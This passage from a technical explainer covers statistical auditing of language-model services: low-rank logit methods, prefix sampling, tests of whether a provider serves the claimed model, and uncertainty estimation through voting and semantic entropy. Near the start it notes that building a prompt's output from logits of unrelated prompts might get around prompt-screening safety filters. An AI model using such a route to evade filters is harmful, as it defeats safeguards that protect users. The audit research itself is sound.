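Real models have this property only approximately, but Golowich and colleagues could still use it to generate text. They approximated one prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. They then queried the language model OLMo-1b only on those other prompts, combined the logits with the same weights and sampled a continuation of the original prompt. The text was coherent, and its distribution was closer to the model's own than that of an earlier training checkpoint. They warn that the method might get around safety filters that screen prompts. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and appeared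 early in pretraining, so it isn't simply a result of the network's architecture.

In a second paper, Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that learns an entire model of low logit rank using logit access. Since the full rows are far too long to write down, it compares them only on a short list of test continuations:

1. Draw texts from the model. For each position, choose a set of beginnings whose rows can be combined to approximate the rows of other beginnings.
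2. Draw new texts and express the row at each point in a text as a weighted sum of the chosen rows. Solve for the weights at all positions together and limit their size, because updating them one token at a time could make them grow exponentially.
3. Check whether the weighted sums also give the right logits for continuations that are not on the list.
4. If they are wrong for some continuation, add it to the list and start again. Otherwise, stop.

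Each continuation added in step 4 contributes a direction the list did not yet cover. A table of rank d allows only about d such directions at each position, up to logarithmic factors, so the loop must end. The result is a new sampler that does not need access to the original model. The running time is polynomial in the text length, the vocabulary size and the rank.

The researchers tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

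Golowich and colleagues describe the theorem as the first learning guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models, but it requires far greater accuracy than they observed. The theorem guarantees something useful only if the average error of a rank-d approximation is below about d⁻⁹·⁵. In measurements on OLMo2-1b, with ranks from 5 to 500, the error fell only as about d⁻⁰·¹. Ignoring constants, at rank 500 the theorem requires an error of about 10⁻²⁶, while the measured trend gives about 0.5. At that rate, halving the error would require increasing the rank about 1,000-fold. No rank would satisfy the requirement, so the theorem doesn't yet apply to the models that motivated it. They acknowledge the gap and ask whether the dependence on d can be removed.

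Replacing the logits with prefix samples can take an extremely large number of draws. If every logit is within λ of the average, estimating one set of logits takes a number of draws proportional to e^(2λ) times the vocabulary size. For λ = 10 and Qwen's vocabulary, this is about 7 × 10¹³, before allowing for the desired accuracy. The number is so large because the auditor needs to know the logits of even the least likely tokens.

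Raising the temperature can reduce the number of draws needed, because it divides all the logits by the same number and makes rare tokens more common. At temperature 10, the limit of 10 becomes 1. The auditor then has to measure the smaller logits ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as many draws, but the total is still only about 10⁸. The auditor can't do this if the service fixes the temperature. In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues posed as an open problem whether prefix samples at the ordinary temperature could be enough without exponentially many draws. A sufficiently accurate method would also give an efficient way to learn a class of yes-or-no functions that no known method appears to learn efficiently.

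### When prefix sampling is unavailable or does not help

These methods work on a commercial service only if it lets the auditor supply the beginning of a reply. Anthropic's developer documentation calls this feature prefill. If the last message in a request has the assistant's role, the model continues directly from its text. Models without prefill return an error for such requests. The auditor could instead put the beginning in the user's message and ask the model to continue it, but that changes the prompt and therefore the output distribution.

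An auditor can also draw complete outputs and keep only those with the right beginning. This works for common beginnings. But if the beginning consists of ten tokens, each with a conditional probability of 0.5, only one output in 1,024 will have it, so collecting 2,000 such outputs takes about two million draws. Anyone can run prefix sampling on a model whose weights are public, but they can then read its logits as well.

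Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because an auditor can't fix the first half of a trace they can't see or write. According to an Anthropic support page, developers who use Claude through its programming interface receive its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back with later messages so that the model has the full context. For affected accounts, the interface returns an error if anything before a reasoning block has changed, unless the developer drops the block. An auditor therefore can't put the same trace after a different prompt to see how the answer changes.

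Many image generators do not produce their output in sequence. A generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture determines all the pixels together, so it has no stage at which an auditor could supply the top half and have it generate the rest. Finding random numbers that produce a given top half can be hard, and sampling them with the right probabilities is harder still. The chain rule still holds for the pixels, but the auditor has no efficient way to sample from the conditional distributions in that rule.

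Even with full prefix access to a reasoning model, the auditor can estimate the probability of only one transcript at a time, and so cannot compute an answer's marginal probability by summing over all the reasoning traces that could lead to it. Prefix sampling can still show how an answer depends on the reasoning before it, as in the example with three traces.

If the auditor also knows the probabilities of those three traces, they can divide the samples among the traces in proportion to those probabilities. This estimates the overall rate of "yes" as accurately as counting answers does, with about 40 percent fewer samples, because the number of samples from each trace no longer varies by chance. With real traces, the auditor could divide the samples only by the first few tokens of the trace, which would help little if the answer depended mostly on what the model wrote later.

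## How do auditors tell from samples which model is being served?

Many companies sell access to the same language models. When a customer requests a model by name, the text that comes back doesn't prove which model wrote it. The provider may have stored each of the model's weights in fewer bits to save money (quantization), sent some requests to a cheaper model, or added its own instructions. An auditor can check for such changes by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy, which the auditor can run privately if the model's weights are public. If the model is closed, the developer's own service can be the reference, which allows audits of resellers but not of the developer.

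Comparing two samplers takes much less work than describing either one, because a comparison needs only one feature that differs, while a description has to get the probabilities of all outputs about right. If the reference answers 42 in 90 percent of replies when asked for a random number, and the service does so in 40 percent, a few dozen replies are enough to show that the distributions differ. The auditor doesn't need to know beforehand how often 42 should appear, because the reference provides that frequency. The N^(2/3) rate for comparing two unknown distributions applies when the auditor wants to detect every possible difference. Practical tests miss some differences but need only a few hundred replies.

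### The hypothesis

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a standard problem in statistics. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the reference answers prompt x with reply y, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the service. With the same requested decoding settings, the null hypothesis is that

P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every chosen prompt x and every reply y.

A test calculates a number from the two sets of replies and rejects the hypothesis that their distributions are equal if that number would be unusual if it were true. The false-alarm rate is the chance of rejecting when the distributions are equal, and auditors often set it at 5 percent. The power is the chance of rejecting when they differ, and it depends on how the distributions differ and on the number of replies.

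A rejection is evidence that the service differs from the reference on at least one of the chosen prompts. It doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a different model, lower numerical precision, a hidden system prompt or a missing space at the start of each reply.

### Comparing strings by maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a measure of how similar two replies to the same prompt are:

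MMD = (average similarity between two reference replies) + (average similarity between two service replies) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference reply and a service reply).

If the distributions are equal, the three averages have the same expected value and the MMD is 0 apart from random variation. Suppose every reply is "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.61 in one distribution and 0.55 in the other, and the similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then 0.5242 + 0.5050 − 2 × 0.5110 = 0.0072. This equals the sum of the squared differences in the probabilities of "yes" and "no", 0.06² + 0.06².

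A small sample of long replies will probably contain no exact matches, so Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies have the same token. This detects partial similarity, but it compares each position separately. For example, if the reference returns "yes yes" or "no no" with equal chance, while the service returns all four combinations of "yes" and "no" equally often, both return "yes" half the time at each position. The expected MMD is therefore 0, although the total variation distance is 0.5.

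The auditor can use a permutation test to decide whether an observed MMD is too large to be chance:

1. Pool the replies from the reference and the service.
2. Shuffle the labels that record where each reply came from, and calculate the MMD again.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original one. Reject equality if this share is below 5 percent.

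If the distributions are equal, the labels are arbitrary, so the original MMD should be similar to those calculated after shuffling the labels. An auditor who can easily sample from the reference can instead draw many pairs of samples from it and calculate the MMD for each pair, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments. Neither method requires probabilities from the reference.

The evaluation used 25 prompts that each asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with ten replies per prompt and 50 tokens per reply. With these 250 replies, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against a range of quantized and watermarked models, and false-alarm rates between 4 and 7 percent. However, power varied greatly between models. The test detected a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama-3 8B 93 percent of the time and an 8-bit version 79 percent of the time. It detected the 8-bit version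 of the newer Llama-3.1 8B only 8 percent of the time, and that of Google's Gemma-2 9B only 6 percent of the time, which is no better than the false-alarm rate.

### The audit of Llama services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Honest providers commonly store weights at 32 or 16 bits, so they used a reference copy at each precision and rejected a service only if it differed from both. This keeps the false-alarm rate at its chosen level for a service that matches either copy, but lowers the test's power. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required a rejection in at least half of them.

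The test flagged 11 of the 31 services, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed all of theirs. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the reference, about the same as the MMD between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference's, which could be due to a different model or different decoding settings.

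### Ranking one reply among many

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request only one reply to each prompt from the service. They use 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and generate 100 replies to each with a local copy of the reference model. To score every reply, they rank all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely under the reference model, then average the logarithms of the chosen tokens' ranks.

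The auditor then finds the share of local replies that score below the service's reply, breaking ties at random. If the service is running the reference model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones, so over 100 prompts the shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from an even spread. The auditor needs the reference's token ranks as well as its replies, which limits the method to models the auditor can run locally.

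Zhu and colleagues measured power as the share of replaced replies rose from 0 to 100 percent, then averaged over that range. A test that rejected 5 percent of the time regardless of the replies would score 0.05. With 100 replies from the service for each test, the averages were:

| Replacement | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma-2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
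| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 8-bit Gemma-2 9B | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 8-bit Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test is better than MMD at detecting 4-bit quantization, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit quantization with so few replies. On one commercial service, MMD rejected equality every time, while the rank test rejected it 19 percent of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

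### Fingerprints from single words

An auditor can also ask for very short answers and count how often each one occurs. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) gave 165 models ten tasks in four languages: picking a random number from each of two ranges, picking a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, flipping a coin, and naming a favourite number and a favourite colour. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

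For each prompt, Bruckner compares two sets of answer frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for answers with no overlap. The average over the prompts is the distance between two models. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The auditor accepts a provider's claim if the distance to the reference is below a threshold. With the threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, the method rejected 7.3 percent of true claims and accepted 7.3 percent of false ones, using about 600 one-word answers. With eight prompts and about 120 answers, the error rate was 10.6 percent. The auditor does not need probabilities from the reference.

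These error rates are low for such a cheap test, but an auditor who checked 100 honest services would still wrongly accuse about seven on average. The tests of true claims in this experiment also compared answers collected through the same mix of providers. When different providers served the same model, the median distance rose to 0.227, and ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5 percent of pairs of different models. Bruckner says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, but this is too strong, because 95 percent of different-model pairs also exceed that cutoff. The paper rightly notes that updated weights or openly permitted quantization could explain such differences.

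Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because their answers come from a different process. Many current models work this way, so an auditor would have to remeasure the method's error rates before using it on them.

### Betting against the provider

The tests above fix the number of replies in advance. If an auditor instead reruns an ordinary test as replies arrive and stops at the first rejection, the false-alarm rate rises. In a simulation in *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026), a standard test at the 5 percent level raised a false alarm in 32 percent of runs when it was rerun every ten observations.

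Sequential tests avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet on each reply:

1. Choose a prompt and a scoring rule that gives every possible reply a positive score. A reply should get a high score if it seems more typical of the service than of the reference.
2. Get one reply from the service and eight from the reference, all to the same prompt.
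3. Multiply the wealth by nine times the service reply's share of the total score.
4. Reject equality as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, update the scoring rule and continue.

Suppose one of the nine replies scores 2 and the others score 1. If the service's reply has the high score, the auditor's wealth grows by a factor of 9 × 2/10 = 1.8. If not, it shrinks by a factor of 9 × 1/10 = 0.9. When the service runs the reference model, its reply has the high score one time in nine, so the average factor is 1/9 × 1.8 + 8/9 × 0.9 = 1, and the auditor can't expect a profit. If the service's reply always had the high score, the wealth would pass 20 after six replies.

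Statisticians call each factor an e-value. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has a chance of at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the evidence after every reply and stop at any time, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. This holds for any scoring rule fixed before the reply arrives, though a poor rule makes detection slower.

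Bortolato used this method to audit a small Qwen model stored at 8 bits. The prompts asked for random digits, a number, a colour or coin flips, and neither side had to supply probabilities. The simulated service sent either 30 percent of all queries, or half of the colour and number queries, to a 4-bit version, a 3-bit version or a smaller model. The auditor learned the scoring rule during the audit and chose prompts based on which had produced winning bets. Detection took a median of 36 to 218 queries, depending on the replacement and the learning method. Choosing prompts this way took up to 61 percent fewer queries than choosing them at random. At most 5.3 percent of honest runs of up to 400 queries raised a false alarm, which is within random variation of 5 percent.

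A scoring rule trained beforehand on a suspected replacement was faster in the routing cases, needing 23 to 50 queries. But when the service favoured the original model's most common replies, as a lower temperature would, this rule never detected the change. The rules learned during the audit detected it after 78 to 130 queries.

Auditors can also use bets to estimate what fraction of requests a service sends to another model. In the method from *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026), the auditor names a suspected replacement and runs a separate series of bets against each candidate fraction, such as 0, 5 or 10 percent. The fractions not yet ruled out form a confidence set, which remains valid however often the auditor checks it. *SLICE* tests this on replies from two Qwen models, with 10 percent coming from the smaller one. Over 300 replies, the set wrongly excluded the true fraction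 in fewer than 10 percent of runs, as intended. An interval designed for a single look exceeded that limit when checked continuously. The estimate depends on the auditor naming the right replacement.

### Honest providers that fail

Two providers can run the same weights and still produce different text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of five models fixed and added one of three system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant" or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Across the 15 combinations of model and message, MMD rejected equality of the output distributions ten times and the rank test did so eight times. MMD rejected equality for three of the five models even when the added message was a single space.

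Most of these rejections were probably correct, because the null hypothesis concerns the distribution of replies and a system message changes that distribution. Wang and colleagues count them as false positives because the model was the same, but whether to call them errors depends on whether the provider promised certain weights or certain behaviour. A customer who has built a product around a model's usual replies may care about a hidden system prompt as much as about quantization.

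AgentProv tests for the weights more directly by comparing which tools a model chooses. Each of its 20 tasks lists, in random order, several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. The auditor collects 50 choices per task and applies MMD to the frequencies, which takes 1,000 queries and no access to the model's probabilities. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 different models and never rejected equality when comparing a model with itself. In the system-message experiment, it rejected equality in only one of the 15 cases.

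Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead widen the null hypothesis. They count a provider as honest if its replies fit any of 16 to 19 configurations, which cover different temperatures, token cutoffs, precisions, system prompts and penalties for repeating words. The test has three steps:

1. Measure how surprising each reply is under the reference model, compared with what the model itself would typically write.
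2. Find the single temperature at which the replies as a whole are about as surprising as expected. This absorbs changes that affect all replies.
3. Count the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Reject if there are more of them than honest configurations usually produce.

In experiments, the limit was between five and eight such replies out of 200. The auditor needs the reference's next-token probabilities over its whole vocabulary, because the surprising tokens are often very unlikely. On 26 commercial services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the list, the test flagged one model developer's own service 27 percent of the time. The list is still incomplete. The test flagged a service with its own documented system prompt in 79 percent of audits with short replies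 and 99 percent with long ones.

Hardware causes smaller differences. Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of graphics processor. The rank test detected a difference between the processors 6 to 9 percent of the time and MMD 8 to 14 percent, compared with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the hardware does change the distribution slightly, both rates would probably rise with more replies.

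### Replacing only some of the replies

A provider that sends only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model is much harder to detect with MMD than one that sends all of them. Every difference in frequency shrinks to a tenth, and because MMD sums the squares of these differences, the statistic shrinks to a hundredth. In AgentProv's experiments, the test detected GPT-4o-mini when it replaced GPT-4o on 60 percent of requests, but not on half.

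Counting unusual replies works better, because when a tenth of the replies are replaced, the sample still contains about a tenth of the unusual replies that full replacement would produce. API-TAIL, which uses this approach, had a median power of 99 percent across 16 combinations of replacement model and test conditions, with 200 requests and 10 percent of replies replaced. At 5 percent replacement, its power was as low as 9 percent in one case. The hardest replacement to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the audited models. When its long replies came from the developer's platform, the test detected it at most 7 percent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced.

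Mei and colleagues also required the rank test and MMD to accept the same list of honest configurations. Both tests then had zero power against 10 percent replacement by each audited model's main substitute. The tests were adapted versions, and MMD had only two replies per prompt from each side. But in a separate check with ten replies per prompt, MMD had zero power even at 25 percent replacement. Accepting more kinds of honest behaviour makes it harder for these tests to detect other behaviour.

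The table compares the methods. Their experiments used different models and replacements, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Method | Replies from the service | Needed from the reference | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on text | 250 | Replies | 4–7% | 93% for 4-bit Llama-3 8B; 8% for 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B |
| Rank test | 100 | Replies and token ranks | 6–9% across two processors | Good for some 4-bit models; poor for 8-bit |
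| Single words | About 600 | Replies | 7.3% | 92.7% of false claims |
| Betting | Median 36–218 before detection | Eight replies per query | At most 5.3% | 30% routing or selective routing |
| Tool choices | 1,000 | Tool choices | 0 of 36; 1 of 15 with added system messages | All 630 pairs of models; misses 50% routing |
| API-TAIL | 200 | Full next-token probabilities | At most 6.9% | Median 99% at 10% routing; near zero in the hardest case |

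### When a test does not reject

A service can pass one of these tests without running the reference model. The test may have had little power, as MMD did against 8-bit Gemma, or its statistic may not measure the feature that changed. The service could also behave differently on prompts the auditor didn't send. If a service replaces 1 percent of its replies, a sample of 100 will contain no replaced replies 37 percent of the time, and no analysis of such a sample can reveal the replacement. A dishonest provider may also try to defeat the test.

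To show that two services are close, an auditor has to reject the hypothesis that they differ by at least some stated amount. This is infeasible with independent samples if the difference is measured as total variation distance over long texts. It is more practical for a narrower quantity, such as the fraction of requests sent to a named replacement model. If the confidence set in the method of Cortinovis and colleagues contains only fractions below 3 percent, the auditor has evidence that the service sends less than 3 percent of these requests to the named replacement. The provider could still be using another model that the auditor hasn't considered.

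### Whether a difference matters

With enough replies, a sensitive test will reject almost any service, because even tiny differences in arithmetic, like those between vLLM and SGLang, change the distribution. A small p-value therefore shows that a difference exists, but not that a customer would notice it. Prefix sampling can in principle estimate how large the difference is, but it can't determine whether the difference matters.

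Gao and colleagues compared MMD with the difference in accuracy on a set of programming tasks. MMD explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs of versions of a model had similarly low accuracy but a large MMD, because they failed in different ways. For example, Llama-3.1 8B as served by Perplexity wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit copy that the researchers ran themselves wrote nonsense.

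After a test rejects the hypothesis that two services have the same output distribution, the auditor can measure how often each produces results that matter to users, such as correct answers, refusals or dangerous advice. If about 80 percent of answers are correct, 1,000 independent replies from each service are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

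## How are a model's uncertainty and priors estimated from repeated answers?

Tests that compare two services use a model's answers to identify it. Researchers also use repeated answers from a single model to estimate how likely it is to give each answer, how uncertain it is about a question, and what it assumes before it sees any evidence. The next section covers whether such estimates should be called beliefs.

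### Counting answers or averaging probabilities

An auditor can estimate a reasoning model's answer marginal (the probability of each final answer, summed over all possible reasoning) by running the model many times on one prompt and counting the final answers. This is a Monte Carlo estimate because it uses a limited number of random runs in place of the full sum. Its error bars are calculated in the same way as for any other sample frequency.

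An auditor with logit access can instead sample traces z, read off P(a|x,z), the probability of the answer given each trace, and average these probabilities. This estimate has the same expected value as counting answers, but it removes the randomness of sampling the final answer. In the three-trace model, where P(yes) is 0.61, a single counted answer has a variance of 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 0.238. The probability of "yes" after a random trace is 0.9, 0.2 or 0.5, with a variance of 0.095. Averaging therefore needs about 40 percent as many runs for the same precision.

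*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) found a much larger reduction in the runs needed. Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose between two brands of diapers, or neither, at 16 different prices, with 1,000 runs per price. In each run they recorded the choice and the probabilities at the first token that settled it. The choices had an average variance of 0.1109 and the probabilities 0.0046, so counting choices would take about 24 times as many runs to reach the same accuracy. For estimates of price sensitivity, using the probabilities cut the runs needed by a factor of about twenty with GPT-4o and six with the newer GPT-5.2.

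GPT-4o did almost no reasoning in this experiment. The deciding token came, on average, about six tokens into the reply, usually after "I would choose". A long reasoning trace will often settle the answer before it ends. P(a|x,z) is then close to 0 or 1, and averaging it is only slightly more precise than counting answers. Sun and Zhang prove that the two methods are equally precise if P(a|x,z) is always exactly 0 or 1. Auditors of reasoning models, who often cannot see logits, may therefore lose little precision by counting answers.

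Counting answers and averaging reported probabilities give the same estimate only if the service samples at temperature 1 and excludes no tokens. Suppose that after some trace the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, but the service samples at temperature 0.5. "Yes" then comes up with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99. If the service reports the unadjusted 0.9, counting still measures the served configuration, but averaging does not.

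An auditor estimating the marginal should score each multi-token answer by the product of its token probabilities. *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each multiple-choice option by the average log-probability of its tokens after a partial trace, then rescales the scores to sum to 1. Averaging avoids penalizing options for their length, but the resulting scores are no longer P(a|x,z). Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.5, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1. The model is equally likely to write either, but their scores are 0.39 and 0.61. This does no harm in the paper's system, which uses the scores to predict whether one trace is enough or the question needs more. On average, the system used 72 percent fewer tokens than full multi-trace sampling and lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

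The answer format can also shift the result. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific discovery, warns that if a model's internal estimate for a hypothesis is 0.75, repeated "true" or "false" answers will overstate it. The system therefore offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and scores them 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The paper attributes the overstatement to independent sampling, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that said "true" 75 percent of the time would average 0.75. The overstatement arises if the model nearly always gives the answer it favours. The frequency of "true" then correctly estimates how often the model answers "true", but it is a poor guide to the model's internal estimate.

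Answers generated at temperature 0 do not reveal the marginal either, even if they still vary. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that batching causes small numerical differences, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the text may then diverge. This variation reflects the server's workload. They also note that providers may replace a model without changing its name, so an auditor should collect all the answers within a short period.

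### Voting and sharpening

Self-consistency, a widely used way to make a model more accurate, samples several reasoning traces and keeps the most common final answer. This estimates the mode of the answer marginal, which is the answer with the highest total probability. The mode of the three-trace model is "yes", which a vote of five traces returns only about 70 percent of the time and a vote of 101 traces returns about 99 percent of the time.

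Some researchers also use the winner's share of the vote as a measure of confidence. With few traces, this share overestimates the winning answer's probability on average, because the vote selects whichever answer happened to come up most often. In the three-trace model, the winner's share averages 0.76 with two traces and 0.71 with five, although no answer has a probability above 0.61. An auditor can avoid this bias by estimating the winning answer's probability from fresh samples.

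Arzhantsev and colleagues propose a softer version of the vote, which they call marginal sharpening. It raises each answer's marginal probability to a power α and rescales:

P(a|x)^α / Σ P(b|x)^α,

where the sum runs over all answers b. At α = 1 nothing changes, and as α grows the result approaches the mode. For the three-trace model, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.61 to 0.71 at α = 2 and to 0.86 at α = 4.

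When the power is a whole number K, P(a|x)^K is the probability that K independent runs all end in a. An auditor with only samples could therefore draw from the sharpened distribution for K = 2 by collecting answers in pairs and keeping the pairs that agree. About 52 percent of pairs from the three-trace model agree, and 71 percent of those say "yes". For long answers this is hopeless, since two runs almost never write exactly the same program. Arzhantsev and colleagues instead build one answer that suits several traces at once:

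1. Draw K reasoning traces for the prompt.
2. For each possible next token of the answer, multiply together its probabilities after each of the K traces. Rescale the products and sample a token.
3. Add the token to the answer and repeat until the answer is complete.

This only approximates the sharpened distribution, because it ignores how choosing one token affects agreement on later ones. The full method uses several groups of K traces and gives more weight to those that fit the answer so far. It requires token probabilities and control over decoding, which customers of closed services do not have.

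An earlier method, power sampling, sharpens the distribution over complete transcripts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) does this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly picks a random point in the text, regenerates everything after it and uses a fixed rule to accept or reject the new version. The two methods can make different answers most likely. Suppose one transcript with probability 0.4 leads to answer A, and three transcripts with probability 0.2 each lead to answer B. Squaring the transcript probabilities gives A a probability of 0.16/0.28 ≈ 0.57, while squaring each answer's total probability gives A 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31.

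Arzhantsev and colleagues tested marginal sharpening with K = 32 on the model Qwen3-8B. It solved 92.4 percent of the competition problems in MATH-500, compared with 84.5 percent for ordinary sampling and 93.2 percent for a vote among 32 answers. On the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench, it solved 34.3 percent, compared with 29.6 percent for ordinary sampling and 30.9 percent for voting. Voting works well when software can recognize equivalent answers, as it can for mathematical expressions, but it splits the vote between programs that do the same thing and are written differently. Power sampling was too slow to finish on this model. On a smaller model, it took 115 minutes per problem, compared with three minutes for marginal sharpening.

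These gains are in accuracy. Sharpening exaggerates the model's preference by design, so a sharpened probability does not estimate how often a user will see the answer.

### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy turns a set of sampled answers into one number for uncertainty. The auditor samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

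−Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. An entropy of 0.90 nats corresponds to an even choice among about 2.5 meanings.

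The method became widely known through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). *SENECA* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues with the original version, which weighted the groups by token probabilities. It credits the *Nature* study with the version that only counts answers. Two answers share a group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a group as answers to "What is the capital of France?" Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

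The study aimed to detect confabulations, defined as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. The main experiment covered six open models and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple arithmetic. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1. The study scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

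Counting answers worked about as well as using token probabilities. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports results for both methods with Falcon-7B, one of the older models, on the same five question sets, and they never differ by more than 0.013.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy of its answers is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect such errors, which a model may learn from common misconceptions in its training data. Low entropy shows only that the answers are stable, so an auditor needs other evidence that they are right.

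### Grouping, temperature and sample size

The grouping rule can change the entropy as much as the answers do. In the example, a looser rule that merged the two smaller groups would lower the entropy from 0.90 to 0.67, and a stricter one that split the group of six in half would raise it to 1.31. In one case from the *Nature* study, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. A prompt that asked only for the year would have avoided this.

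In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), replacing the usual test for grouping equivalent answers raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726, averaged over 18 combinations of models and datasets. Token probabilities made much less difference for Falcon-7B. An auditor with a limited budget should probably improve the grouping rule before paying for logits.

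Lowering the sampling temperature directly lowers the entropy. If each of the three meanings in the example were a single token, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59. At temperature 0, the entropy would be 0 for every question, however uncertain the model was. Entropies are therefore comparable only if the auditor sampled the answers under the same settings.

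Without a correction for missing mass, small samples also make the estimated entropy too low on average. If a model gives three meanings with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, samples of ten answers give an average estimated entropy of about 0.78, compared with a true value of 0.90. About 35 percent of these samples don't include the rarest meaning.

### Tests on newer models

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested two signals that need no logits. One is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. The other is stated confidence, a number from 1 to 100 that the prompt asks the model to write next to its answer. They tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. Most of the tasks were multiple choice, so the answers were easy to group. The table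 shows the average AUROC.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two samples, agreement can only be 50 or 100 percent, which leaves most questions tied. Even with eight samples, agreement predicts errors slightly less well than stated confidence on average, though it does better on some tasks, including law and the AIME mathematics competition. Combining agreement and stated confidence over two samples predicts errors better than using either alone over eight.

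Agreement between repeated answers also seems to be a less informative signal of uncertainty for models that reason at length. Del and colleagues compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b at equal compute and found that agreement was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning. A long trace may already include and rule out alternatives that would otherwise have appeared as disagreement between runs.

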